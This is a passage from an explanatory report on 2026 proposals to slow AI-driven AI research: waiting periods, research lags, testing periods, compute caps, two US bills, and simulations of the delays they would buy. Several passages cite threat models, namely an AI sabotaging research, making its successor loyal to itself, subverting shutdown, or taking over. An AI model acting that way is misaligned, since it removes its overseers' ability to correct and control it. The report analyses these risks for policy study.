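The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is about preventing such a rapid takeoff. In it, the American and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes it as the least bad plan it knows of. Alexander calls it a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

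In *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, Buteau interprets the plan as an argument for a treaty on compute instead of voluntary promises by companies. Limiting chips would restrict both AI researchers and their experiments, but it would not be enough for a ten-year delay if algorithms kept improving. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months, and at that rate the same chips could do roughly a million times as much after ten years. Plan A therefore also has to hold back algorithmic progress, and it restricts the dangerous kinds. These restrictions go further than a rule on internal use, because a dangerous algorithm matters whether a person or an AI discovers it.

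As evidence, this scenario has the same limits as *AI 2027*. A coherent account of two governments cooperating for a decade does not show that they are likely to cooperate. Kokotajlo discussed how they might reach an agreement, and what could happen if they don't, in an 80,000 Hours interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The plan would be harder to carry out on the timeline in the group's later November forecast. Plan A assumed that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which left more than three years to negotiate. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the governments may have about a year.

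## Proposed limits and bans on using AI to build AI

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States could act to slow a takeoff without waiting for a treaty, by starting with rules for its own companies and trying to extend them to other countries later. They think this would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

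The table compares five rules of this kind from the second half of 2026: Amodei's waiting period, two rules from the AI Futures Project, the testing period that Anna Wang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, and Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute.

| Rule | What it forbids | When it applies | What stays allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
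| Waiting period (Amodei) | Using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable | For 60 to 90 days, if the model is significantly more capable | Safety work, office work, research with older models | A government agency, which may lengthen the wait |
| Nine-month lag (AI Futures Project) | Using a model for AI research | Until nine months after its training ends | Training, sales, research with older models | The government sets the lag; auditors classify uses |
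| Capability freeze (AI Futures Project) | Using any model above a set level for AI research | Until the government raises the level | Training, sales, research with weaker models | The government sets the level; auditors classify uses |
| Minimum testing period (Wang) | All internal use except safety testing | For 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | Safety testing, further training of the same model | A legislature sets the period; an auditor can make emergency exceptions |
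| Research compute cap (Larsen and Dean) | Spending more than a set share of compute on making models more capable | All the time | Any use of any model within that share | The company classifies its compute; an outside auditor checks |

None of the five delays public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against doing that unless companies also delay internal use.

### Amodei's waiting period

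The waiting period is one of five parts of a law that Amodei outlined on 30 November. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they started to train it or use it internally, submit it to outside tests, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

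During the waiting period, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make later frontier models more capable. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) predicts that the rule would delay ASI by months rather than years, because the company could continue its research with older models.

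The rule covers only work that makes future models more capable, so safety work is exempt. From its first day, a new model could look for holes in the company's security or flaws in its own behaviour. Parekh describes the same exemption in the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts that wait with the longer period Amodei recommends.

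The trigger is less clear, because "significantly greater" needs a baseline. Suppose an agency treats a gain of 5 points on a capability index as significant, and a company improves its model by 4 points every month. If the agency compares each version with the one before, no version has to wait. If it compares each version with the last one that completed a wait, the second version is 8 points ahead and has to wait. Wang's proposal uses the second comparison, so a company cannot avoid the rule by improving its model in small steps. Lifland estimated the effect of Amodei's proposal assuming that every incremental improvement would have to wait, and called that assumption generous.

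The federal waiting period would be a minimum. Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), so California could presumably require a longer wait. Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness.

Amodei would also let the government block a model's release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a well-defined procedure, so that officials can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgements, because people know so little about how to assess these risks. A waiting period requires fewer such judgements, although the agency still has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable, and someone has to judge which work the wait covers.

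### The nine-month lag and the capability freeze

Lifland and colleagues put forward four options in August 2026, after most of a week's work, and call them tentative. A government would start with the simplest, a temporary pause, which it could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Next it would choose between minimum shares of compute for customers and safety and a limit on which models may do AI research. The last option is a ceiling on risk, for example 1% existential risk per month. They consider this ideal in principle but hard to carry out well. (Even a company that stayed just under that ceiling would run a risk of about 11% over a year.)

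The limit on models sets a maximum capability level for models used in AI research. If that level is fixed, the rule is a capability freeze. Lifland and colleagues expect the level to rise over time, and their best guess is to allow a model to be used in AI research perhaps nine months after it finishes training. They argue that this would lengthen the takeoff and delay the point at which an AI system can sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

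A lag is much easier to apply than a freeze, because an auditor can check a date. A freeze requires measuring capability, and METR's wide range of estimates at Anthropic shows how uncertain those measurements can be. A freeze would also become more restrictive every month as the permitted models fell further behind the best ones.

The lag becomes more restrictive only if progress speeds up. If the frontier advances by one index point a month, a nine-month lag keeps researchers 9 points behind it, and doubling the pace widens the gap to 18 points. This is useful in a rule against runaway acceleration because nobody has to notice the acceleration and vote for a stricter limit. Amodei's 60-day wait works the same way, but doubling the pace would widen the gap only from 2 points to 4.

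The length of the waiting time makes a large practical difference. Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, is ready for AI research on 3 May 2027, and its successor, Osprey, starts pretraining on 4 October. In the next table, every waiting time starts on 3 May and Osprey's schedule stays fixed.

| Rule | Heron may start AI research | Days of research before Osprey's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
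| None | 3 May 2027 | 154 |
| Wang's testing period, 10 days | 13 May 2027 | 144 |
| Amodei's wait, 60 days | 2 July 2027 | 94 |
| Amodei's wait, 90 days | 1 August 2027 | 64 |
| Nine-month lag | 3 February 2028 | 0 |

An early version of Osprey would be ready around 31 January 2028, so under the nine-month lag Heron would never work on it. Under Amodei's wait, Heron would still have at least two months to work on Osprey before pretraining, and more during it.

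The lag might not start on 3 May, because the version of Heron that researchers get in May is an early one that the company keeps training. If the lag runs from the end of training, it may not start until late summer. The company could try to shorten the delay by declaring training finished in May and calling any later training an update, so the law would have to define when an update counts as a new model.

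### Wang's minimum testing period

Wang avoids this difficulty by starting the waiting period when the developer makes a filing. The developer would take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Nobody could use that checkpoint inside the company "for purposes beyond safety testing" until the waiting period ended. If the developer later changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match, so the new version would need its own filing and waiting period.

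The developer could meanwhile continue to train the model. Wang considered blocking that too, but decided against it because developers would have an incentive to take fewer checkpoints out for testing, and unused algorithmic improvements would pile up while training was paused. With training allowed, a developer could file a checkpoint every week. Under a 10-day period, its staff would then always be using a version between 10 and 17 days old.

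The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly said its model was not covered would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify. A minimum capability level exempts harmless small models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, such as a patched model that can stop a harmful one, to deal with a specific incident. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

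Wang's purpose, unlike Amodei's, is to give people time to test the model. Wang would lengthen the period because some problems take longer to find in more capable models, such as problems that appear only when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task. If testers could do the same work in three days, this reasoning would support a shorter wait, whereas a speed limit would still require the full 60 days.

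The prohibition is also much wider than Amodei's. Heron could not draft contracts or repair the billing system during the wait, although neither has much to do with takeoff. It might not even be allowed to do AI safety research, though it could undergo safety tests. But this breadth means an auditor doesn't have to decide whether a given piece of work is AI research, since almost any use outside the testing team breaks the rule.

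### Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean's proposed cap limits how much compute goes to AI research, regardless of which model does the research. In their example, a company without the cap uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, including 2% to serve customers whose conversations it trains on. With the cap, the 66% falls to 20%, while the share used to serve customers in the ordinary way rises from 19% to 51%. The rest, which covers safeguards, other research and idle chips, rises from 15% to 29%.

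Lifland and colleagues propose a harsher version, which would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, they would make the company publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company would then gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety research, since its competitors could read that work.

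Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models at all more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and the work of AI agents that help with either. An experiment counts the same whether a person or an agent runs it. The cap therefore restricts human researchers, which the other four rules do not, but it allows a company to use its newest model for AI research from the first day.

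Enforcing the cap requires reliable records of how the company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, including who ran it, on which chips, and with what model or data. The company would publish the resulting shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute reported as non-capabilities went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of that work. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Lifland argues that nearly every rule, including waiting periods, needs such disclosures because a company could otherwise run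 a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to cap research compute. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, so a company that did its safety work well would not have to slow down, whereas a cap applies to every company all the time. Lifland prefers a cap partly because restricting only training runs would let better algorithms accumulate, and a company could use them all at once when it got permission to train.

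### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

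In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Companies would also have to pause development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law would face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"), and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

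The summary doesn't mention AI systems that do AI research, but the bill's pause would affect them, because a company barred from developing advanced AI could not have its agents develop it either. The ban covers development as well as deployment, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a system internal.

The definition of superintelligence is broad enough to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many kinds of work, or that could easily be modified to do so. By that standard, superintelligence would arrive at the start of a takeoff. Read literally, the definition might already cover models on sale, which can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger the sponsors describe but much harder to test for.

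The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would not forbid any of this. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, sponsored it, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, joined as cosponsor on 27 August. PolicyRisk's online bill tracker lists it as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced". Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

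The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to assess trends in AI capabilities, including the ability "to autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI systems. NIST also signs agreements with developers to test frontier models before deployment. The bill would let it sign one only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model. The disclosure could include measures the company already keeps and an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review. The test would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research.

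*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, presents the bill as a response to the July letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were automating research.

The bill would give officials only partial information. It restricts what NIST may sign but doesn't oblige developers to sign anything, so a company could keep its figures private by declining the test. The disclosures would also cover only how the tested model was built. If NIST tested Heron in August 2027, it could ask how an earlier model had helped to build Heron, but not how Heron was already helping to build Osprey, which is what matters for takeoff speed. And a company might never seek a pre-deployment test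 for a model it didn't plan to sell. The British institute in *AI 2027* misses Agent-3 for a similar reason.

Even so, the figures would be useful. Anthropic has published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, but outsiders can't use it to compare Anthropic with other companies. The bill would let NIST ask each developer how it arrived at its number, though it doesn't require a common method.

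### The case for preparing first

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommended building the government's capacity before restricting anything. None of its 23 recommendations would limit a company's use of its own models. They include a consortium to develop ways of verifying how companies use their chips, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. IFP also wants joint guidelines with China and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything that happens in it.

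IFP's main reason is uncertainty. It found good evidence that AI was taking over research tasks, but much less about how much this would speed up progress or what harm would follow. It therefore looked for measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, such as better security for model weights. A waiting period would not qualify, because in that case a company would lose two or three months of its best model's help for no benefit.

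Its other criteria were to focus on serious and irreversible harms, not to slow the spread of existing AI, not to disadvantage cautious companies or countries, and not to create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A waiting period does better on some of these. Customers could still get the new model, and if the rule applied to every company in the country, cautious companies would not fall behind careless domestic rivals.

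IFP doesn't rule out restrictions. It proposes that officials specify in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to serving customers, building applications or making research safer. IFP points out that AI could still progress much faster than it does today under such a policy. It also fears that a government without a plan might respond to a serious accident with something like a ban on data centres.

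IFP noted in August that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, but METR has since found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much time there is to prepare. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would leave several years. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best researchers in 2027. Lifland and colleagues agree that preparation would make limits cheaper and more effective, but they think the government could already impose them with little setup.

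A verification consortium would help enforce a waiting period or a compute cap, so a government could start on IFP's recommendations without giving up the stricter rules. The government would lose time only if it refused to restrict anything until the preparation was complete.

### Six tasks under five rules

IFP leaves open which research activities a government should restrict, and every rule on AI research has to answer that. The boundary is easiest to see with specific jobs. In the next table, a new model such as Heron does six of them during its waiting time:

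- It fixes a kernel, a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip.
- It filters the text on which the company will train its next model.
- It proposes an architecture, a new design for the network.
- It runs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributed.
- It grades outputs, and the grades then serve to train the next model.
- It does red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it fails.

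| Task | Waiting period | Lag or freeze | Testing period | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a kernel | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Counts |
| Filtering data | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Counts |
| Proposing an architecture | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Counts, but needs hardly any compute |
| Running an ablation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Counts, and may need a lot |
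| Grading outputs | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Forbidden | Counts if it improves capabilities at all |
| Red-teaming | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed on the new model itself | Doesn't count if it only improves safety |

The monitoring bill would allow all six, and NIST could ask about any that helped build the model it was testing. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would presumably stop at least the first four, but the bill's summary doesn't define "advanced AI development".

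The sharpest disagreement is over data. Amodei places code for filtering data, along with more efficient chip operations, among the "mundane and unremarkable" activities at the harmless end of self-improvement. Larsen and Dean list data filtering among the central examples of capabilities work. Patel and Han's comparison favours Larsen and Dean's view, because they attribute more of the progress in pretraining to better data, much of it the result of filtering, than to better designs. If a waiting period exempted data filtering, a new model could spend the whole period on one of the most productive parts of AI research.

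Amodei's examples of mundane work may cover less than they seem to. A model assigned to data filtering might write a script to an engineer's instructions, which is routine, or decide which kinds of text would make its successor smarter, which is research. Both would appear in the company's records as data filtering. Faster kernels raise a similar problem because they let the company train a larger model with the same chips. Amodei's proposed wording, under which a new model may not "enhance the capabilities" of future ones, could therefore forbid work he describes as mundane.

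A rule about aims and a rule about effects could treat grading differently. Suppose Heron grades a million answers for factual accuracy, and the company uses the grades to make Osprey more honest. Osprey probably becomes better at science as well. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the wording of Anthropic's voluntary wait, which covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the company could argue that this work was exempt. Larsen and Dean's definition would cover all of it. An auditor can't easily check a researcher's aim, but the effect on capabilities may not be known until Osprey has finished training. Westover and Sheffield prefer to overcount capabilities work, which makes sense here, though it would discourage some useful safety research.

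A compute cap could accommodate red-teaming with little difficulty. Under a lag, the effect on red-teaming depends on whether the rule counts safety research as AI research. If it does, the company would have to test its new model with attacker models at least nine months old, which might miss weaknesses that a stronger model would find. If it doesn't, safety work becomes the obvious place to hide capabilities work, since an agent trying to make a model better at coding would go through much the same steps as Chen and colleagues' safety agents.

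Wang's rule would allow attacks on Heron but perhaps not the use of Heron to attack an older model that customers are using. Continued training of a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as internal use under the rule, so Heron could presumably grade its own answers during training, but not Osprey's. If the company trained Osprey by starting from Heron's weights, it would be hard to say whether Heron was grading its own answers or another model's.

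The cap is weakest on architecture. Proposing a new design might take one model a few minutes, too little compute to notice in a company's disclosure, while the ablations to test it could take thousands of chips. A cap therefore limits how many ideas the company can test, but not how good they are. The other rules would bar the new model from supplying the idea, but they would work only if someone could tell when it had. A tester who spent an afternoon probing Heron's knowledge of network design could come away with a suggestion for Osprey, and the session would look like a safety test in both the transcript and the compute log.

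## Simulations of how much time a limit would buy

No government has tried any of these rules, so estimates of how much time they would gain come from simulations. Most use the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones and how quickly one will follow another.

### The AI Futures Model

The model tracks how much compute a company has put into training and how efficient its software is. It multiplies the two to get effective compute, which represents how capable the company's best AI is. Human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute all contribute to better software, though each gain is harder to find than the last.

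The audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) lists three stages of a takeoff in the model: automating coding, automating research taste and the intelligence explosion. The milestones that matter most for the results below are the Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research, and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can do nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence comes later, when AI is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

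In the model, a waiting period delays the simulated company's use of each new AI for research. With a 60-day wait, the company always does its research with the best AI it had 60 days earlier, while training and experiments continue. A cap on research compute instead reduces the number of chips available for training, experiments and running AI researchers.

Simulating a cap also requires a guess about how much the work in other categories would advance capabilities. Lifland and colleagues simulated their rule, which reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities work. They assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities work, making the effective total 10%.

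### Simulated delays

| Rule | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
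| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and generously assumed that it would cover every small improvement to a model. The real delay could well be shorter.

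Gould and Bostock got somewhat longer delays than Lifland from the same model, mainly because they measured to a later milestone. They found a delay of 126 days, a little over four months, while Lifland found a delay of 3.5 months to TED-AI, presumably for the 60-day end of his range. A wait delays later milestones more, so the delay to superintelligence should be the longest.

Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. In their simulations, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, about twice the longest initial wait Amodei suggests.

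The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. When the run starts, it uses whatever the researchers discovered during those six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

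### Why a wait buys only a few months

A toy model shows how the delay arises. Let *x* be the progress a company has made since the start, measured in years at the old pace. Its research speed is 2^*x*, so each year's worth of progress doubles the speed. The company updates its research models at the start of each quarter.

In the first quarter, the company works at the old pace and makes 0.25 years of progress. Its speed then rises to 2^0.25, or 1.19, times the old pace, so it makes 0.30 years of progress in the second quarter. By the seventh quarter, it makes more than two years of progress in three months.

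With a lag of one quarter, the speed depends on the previous quarter's *x*, so the company keeps its old pace through the second quarter and reaches 1.19 only in the third. The table shows how many quarters the company needs to reach each level. The last column has no lag, but a cap halves the company's speed throughout.

| Progress, in years at the old pace | No limit | One-quarter lag | Speed halved by a cap |
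|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 12.6 |

The lag delays the last level by 1.6 quarters, or nearly five months. This is longer than the one-quarter lag because slower research makes each new model late, and researchers then wait another quarter to use it. But the delay stays modest because researchers can still use older models. Without any AI, the company would need 20 quarters to reach the last level.

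The delay also grows over time, from 0.4 quarters at the first level to 1.6 at the last. Lifland's results have the same pattern, with a delay of about two months at the Superhuman AI Researcher and 3.5 to 5 months at TED-AI.

For a very short lag, there is a simple formula for the delay. If the company is moving at speed *v*, a lag of length *L* puts its research model *v* × *L* behind its best one. This lowers its speed by a fraction of roughly ln 2 × *v* × *L*. One unit of progress would normally take 1/*v*, so it now takes about ln 2 × *L* longer, regardless of the speed. Adding this up gives

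delay ≈ *L* × ln(final speed / initial speed)

Here the speed increases 32-fold, so each day of a very short lag adds about 3.5 days of delay. A longer lag adds less delay per day because the whole company moves more slowly, so its research models don't fall as far behind. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, too, each day of the 14-day wait adds 2.6 days of delay, compared with 2.1 for the 60-day wait. In the toy model, a lag of three quarters, like the nine-month rule, delays the last level by about a year.

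The effect also depends on how sharply progress accelerates. If research speed doubles only with every two years' worth of progress, the one-quarter lag delays progress by 1.2 quarters instead of 1.6. Lifland and colleagues therefore think that even someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up research could accept the rule, since they would expect it to burden companies little.

### A tenth of the research compute

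A deep cut in compute slows research much more than a wait of a few months. Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model suggest that a company with a tenth of its research compute would take about 6 times as long to get from one milestone to a later one, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies equally to compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. Both the full-compute and reduced-compute cases assume that compute stays constant after the first milestone.

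The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its best model and can still discover better algorithms. But the cut hurts it in two ways. It has fewer experiments and AI researchers, so software improves more slowly. It also has less compute for training, so it needs better software to reach the same capability, and the additional improvements are harder to find. Suppose the cut directly makes software progress *d* times slower, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Then

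overall slowdown = (*d* × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If *d* is √10, or about 3.2, and β is 1, the company takes 5.6 times as long. If ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and only the direct slowdown would remain. With a very high β, better software could hardly make up for the lost training compute, and the slowdown would approach a factor of 10.

This result depends heavily on the modification to the model. The standard version multiplies all the compute the company has ever spent on training by its current software efficiency, as if an algorithm discovered today also improved training runs from years ago. In that version, a company with hardly any compute for new training could keep advancing through software alone, and a tenfold cut would slow it by only about half. In the modified version, an algorithm helps only with training done after its discovery.

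Even this version may be too generous to the company, because some improvements require training a new model from scratch. The timing of the cut has a smaller effect. If the cut came two years before an Automated Coder, when people still did more of the research, the median slowdown would be about 5.

The formula also provides a rough check on Larsen and Dean's one-year delay. Their example company spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable, so a 15% cap would reduce that compute by a factor of 4.4. If the slowdown depends on the size of the cut as the formula implies, its research would take about 3.2 times as long (range 2.2 to 3.8). At 3.2 times, the cap would add a year to research that would otherwise take five or six months.

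Their estimate is therefore plausible if the explosion would otherwise arrive around the middle of 2027. If the explosion were further off, the same cap would add more than a year. The basic growth equation, with λ = 0.5, gives a slowdown of only 2.1 times because it includes just the loss of AI labour.

### Caps compared with waiting periods

The simulations seem to favour caps over waiting periods, but the two rules also differ in when they slow research and which models they keep out of it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) think caps are about as good or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. They would support either rule if it turned out to be much more politically feasible than the other.

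A cap has the advantage of slowing research immediately, which matters if a government has only just decided to act and takeoff is already close. In the toy model, a company under the cap takes 6.1 quarters to reach the first level instead of 3.2. The lag has little effect at that stage because the model from a quarter ago is nearly as good as the current one.

But a cap gains much of its time early. In the toy model, more than half of the cap's total delay comes before the company reaches the first level, compared with about 25% of the lag's. Between the third and fifth levels, the cap and the lag each add roughly half a quarter, even though the cap's total delay is more than three times as long. If the cap took effect only after the company reached the first level, it would gain 2.7 quarters instead of 5.6.

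Lifland and colleagues consider time gained early in an intelligence explosion less valuable than time gained late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI could do more to help with alignment and governance. In their own simulations, the nine-month lag allowed faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, compared with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. However, they criticize waiting periods too for slowing research regardless of how dangerous a particular model is.

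A cap lets a company use its newest model to develop the next one from the first day, while a nine-month lag delays both that use and the risk that the model sabotages the work. With the lag, customers would probably be using the model before the company's own researchers could, so the public would have more time to respond to what it can do.

Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two rules. In the toy model, reaching the last level takes 14.7 quarters with the rules combined, slightly longer than the sum of the separate delays would suggest. Enforcing both might take little more work than enforcing one, since Lifland thinks both need the same verified compute disclosures.

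Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disagrees with the preference for caps and would rather block internal deployment than move compute away from capabilities research. He mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, which would keep a model out of internal use because of the danger that particular model posed. Lifland and Dean compare the rules without such assessments, so part of the disagreement is about which kind of system a government would run.

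Lifland and colleagues' August proposals contain a good argument for Hubinger's approach. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next one loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but above all the company should stop using that model until it has a solution. A compute cap doesn't require this, because the model could keep working on its successor within the permitted 15%. A fixed waiting period wouldn't solve the problem either if the company caught the model on day 61.

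The length of the delay would be hard to predict because it would depend on the assessors. If they approved every model within a week, takeoff would hardly slow, but if they rejected several in a row, it could slow more than under any fixed wait. None of the figures in the table would apply. Companies would also have an incentive to press for favourable assessments, a problem that a fixed date avoids.

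How much time a cap gains relative to a wait also depends on what has caused the recent acceleration. METR credited AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Researcher productivity and compute then rise together, and METR credits AI with progress that came from the added compute.

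Tadepalli illustrates this with Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa also used. Under the formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. He concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so data on its research compute would be a better test. Dividing the acceleration into shares could also understate how much a limit on AI labour would slow research. If the company bought those chips because AI could supply enough experiments to fill them, some of them would be less useful without it.

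### How far to trust the results

Every delay in the table comes from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. Gould and Bostock's results show that others can run the model and get similar numbers, but they aren't independent evidence for its assumptions.

The most important assumption is how heavily research depends on experiment compute. In the simulated takeoffs, compute is by far the tightest constraint on research, and adding AI labour makes little difference. This makes a cap look more effective than a wait, so the simulations can't show which rule is better. If labour mattered more than it does in the simulations, using an older AI model would slow the company more.

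The project based its figure for the effect of experiment compute partly on a poll of AI researchers. That may be the best source available, but the spending data and experiments discussed earlier are consistent with quite different values. The estimate for a tenth of the compute is even more sensitive to the current rate of software progress, which is also uncertain.

The December 2025 version of the model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because it predicted smaller gains from AI before full automation. Less than a year later, METR's findings at Anthropic led the project to move its dates sharply earlier. If takeoff is faster than the model predicts, a waiting period would be more effective, judging by the toy model, but a cap would have less time to work before the explosion.

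Independent models offer only partial checks, and their results differ. In the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, only a cap would have any effect. Barnett concludes from the catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But Barnett examined whether each innovation would have fitted under a compute limit. A cap on a company's total research compute also restricts how many ideas it can test, including the ones that fail, so it could slow progress even if every successful idea took little compute to develop.

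A takeoff can also be made safer without being made longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator can take compute for safety research from either capabilities research or customers. Taking it from capabilities research delays the end of the takeoff, while taking it from customers can still greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe without changing any capability date.

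If a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early lowers that chance to 51% in Gan's baseline case. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

These numbers depend on how much safety a given amount of compute produces, which nobody has measured, and on a limit to how much service customers can lose. Still, Gan's result is a reason not to judge a rule only by how many months it adds. Larsen and Dean's example would more than double customers' share of compute, while most of the safety in Gan's model comes from taking compute away from customers.

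## What happens when training and sales continue under a limit

Suppose a law bars a company from using its newest model, Heron, for AI research for nine months, but restricts nothing else. The company's researchers work with older models, while the company trains its next model, Osprey, on schedule, sells Heron from September and spends the revenue on chips. How much the law slows a takeoff depends on what the company and its customers do that the law still allows.

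### Models that pile up

The company might accumulate better models that it can't use for research, then put them all to work when the law ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The post covers limits on training compute and concludes that such a limit causes faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been.

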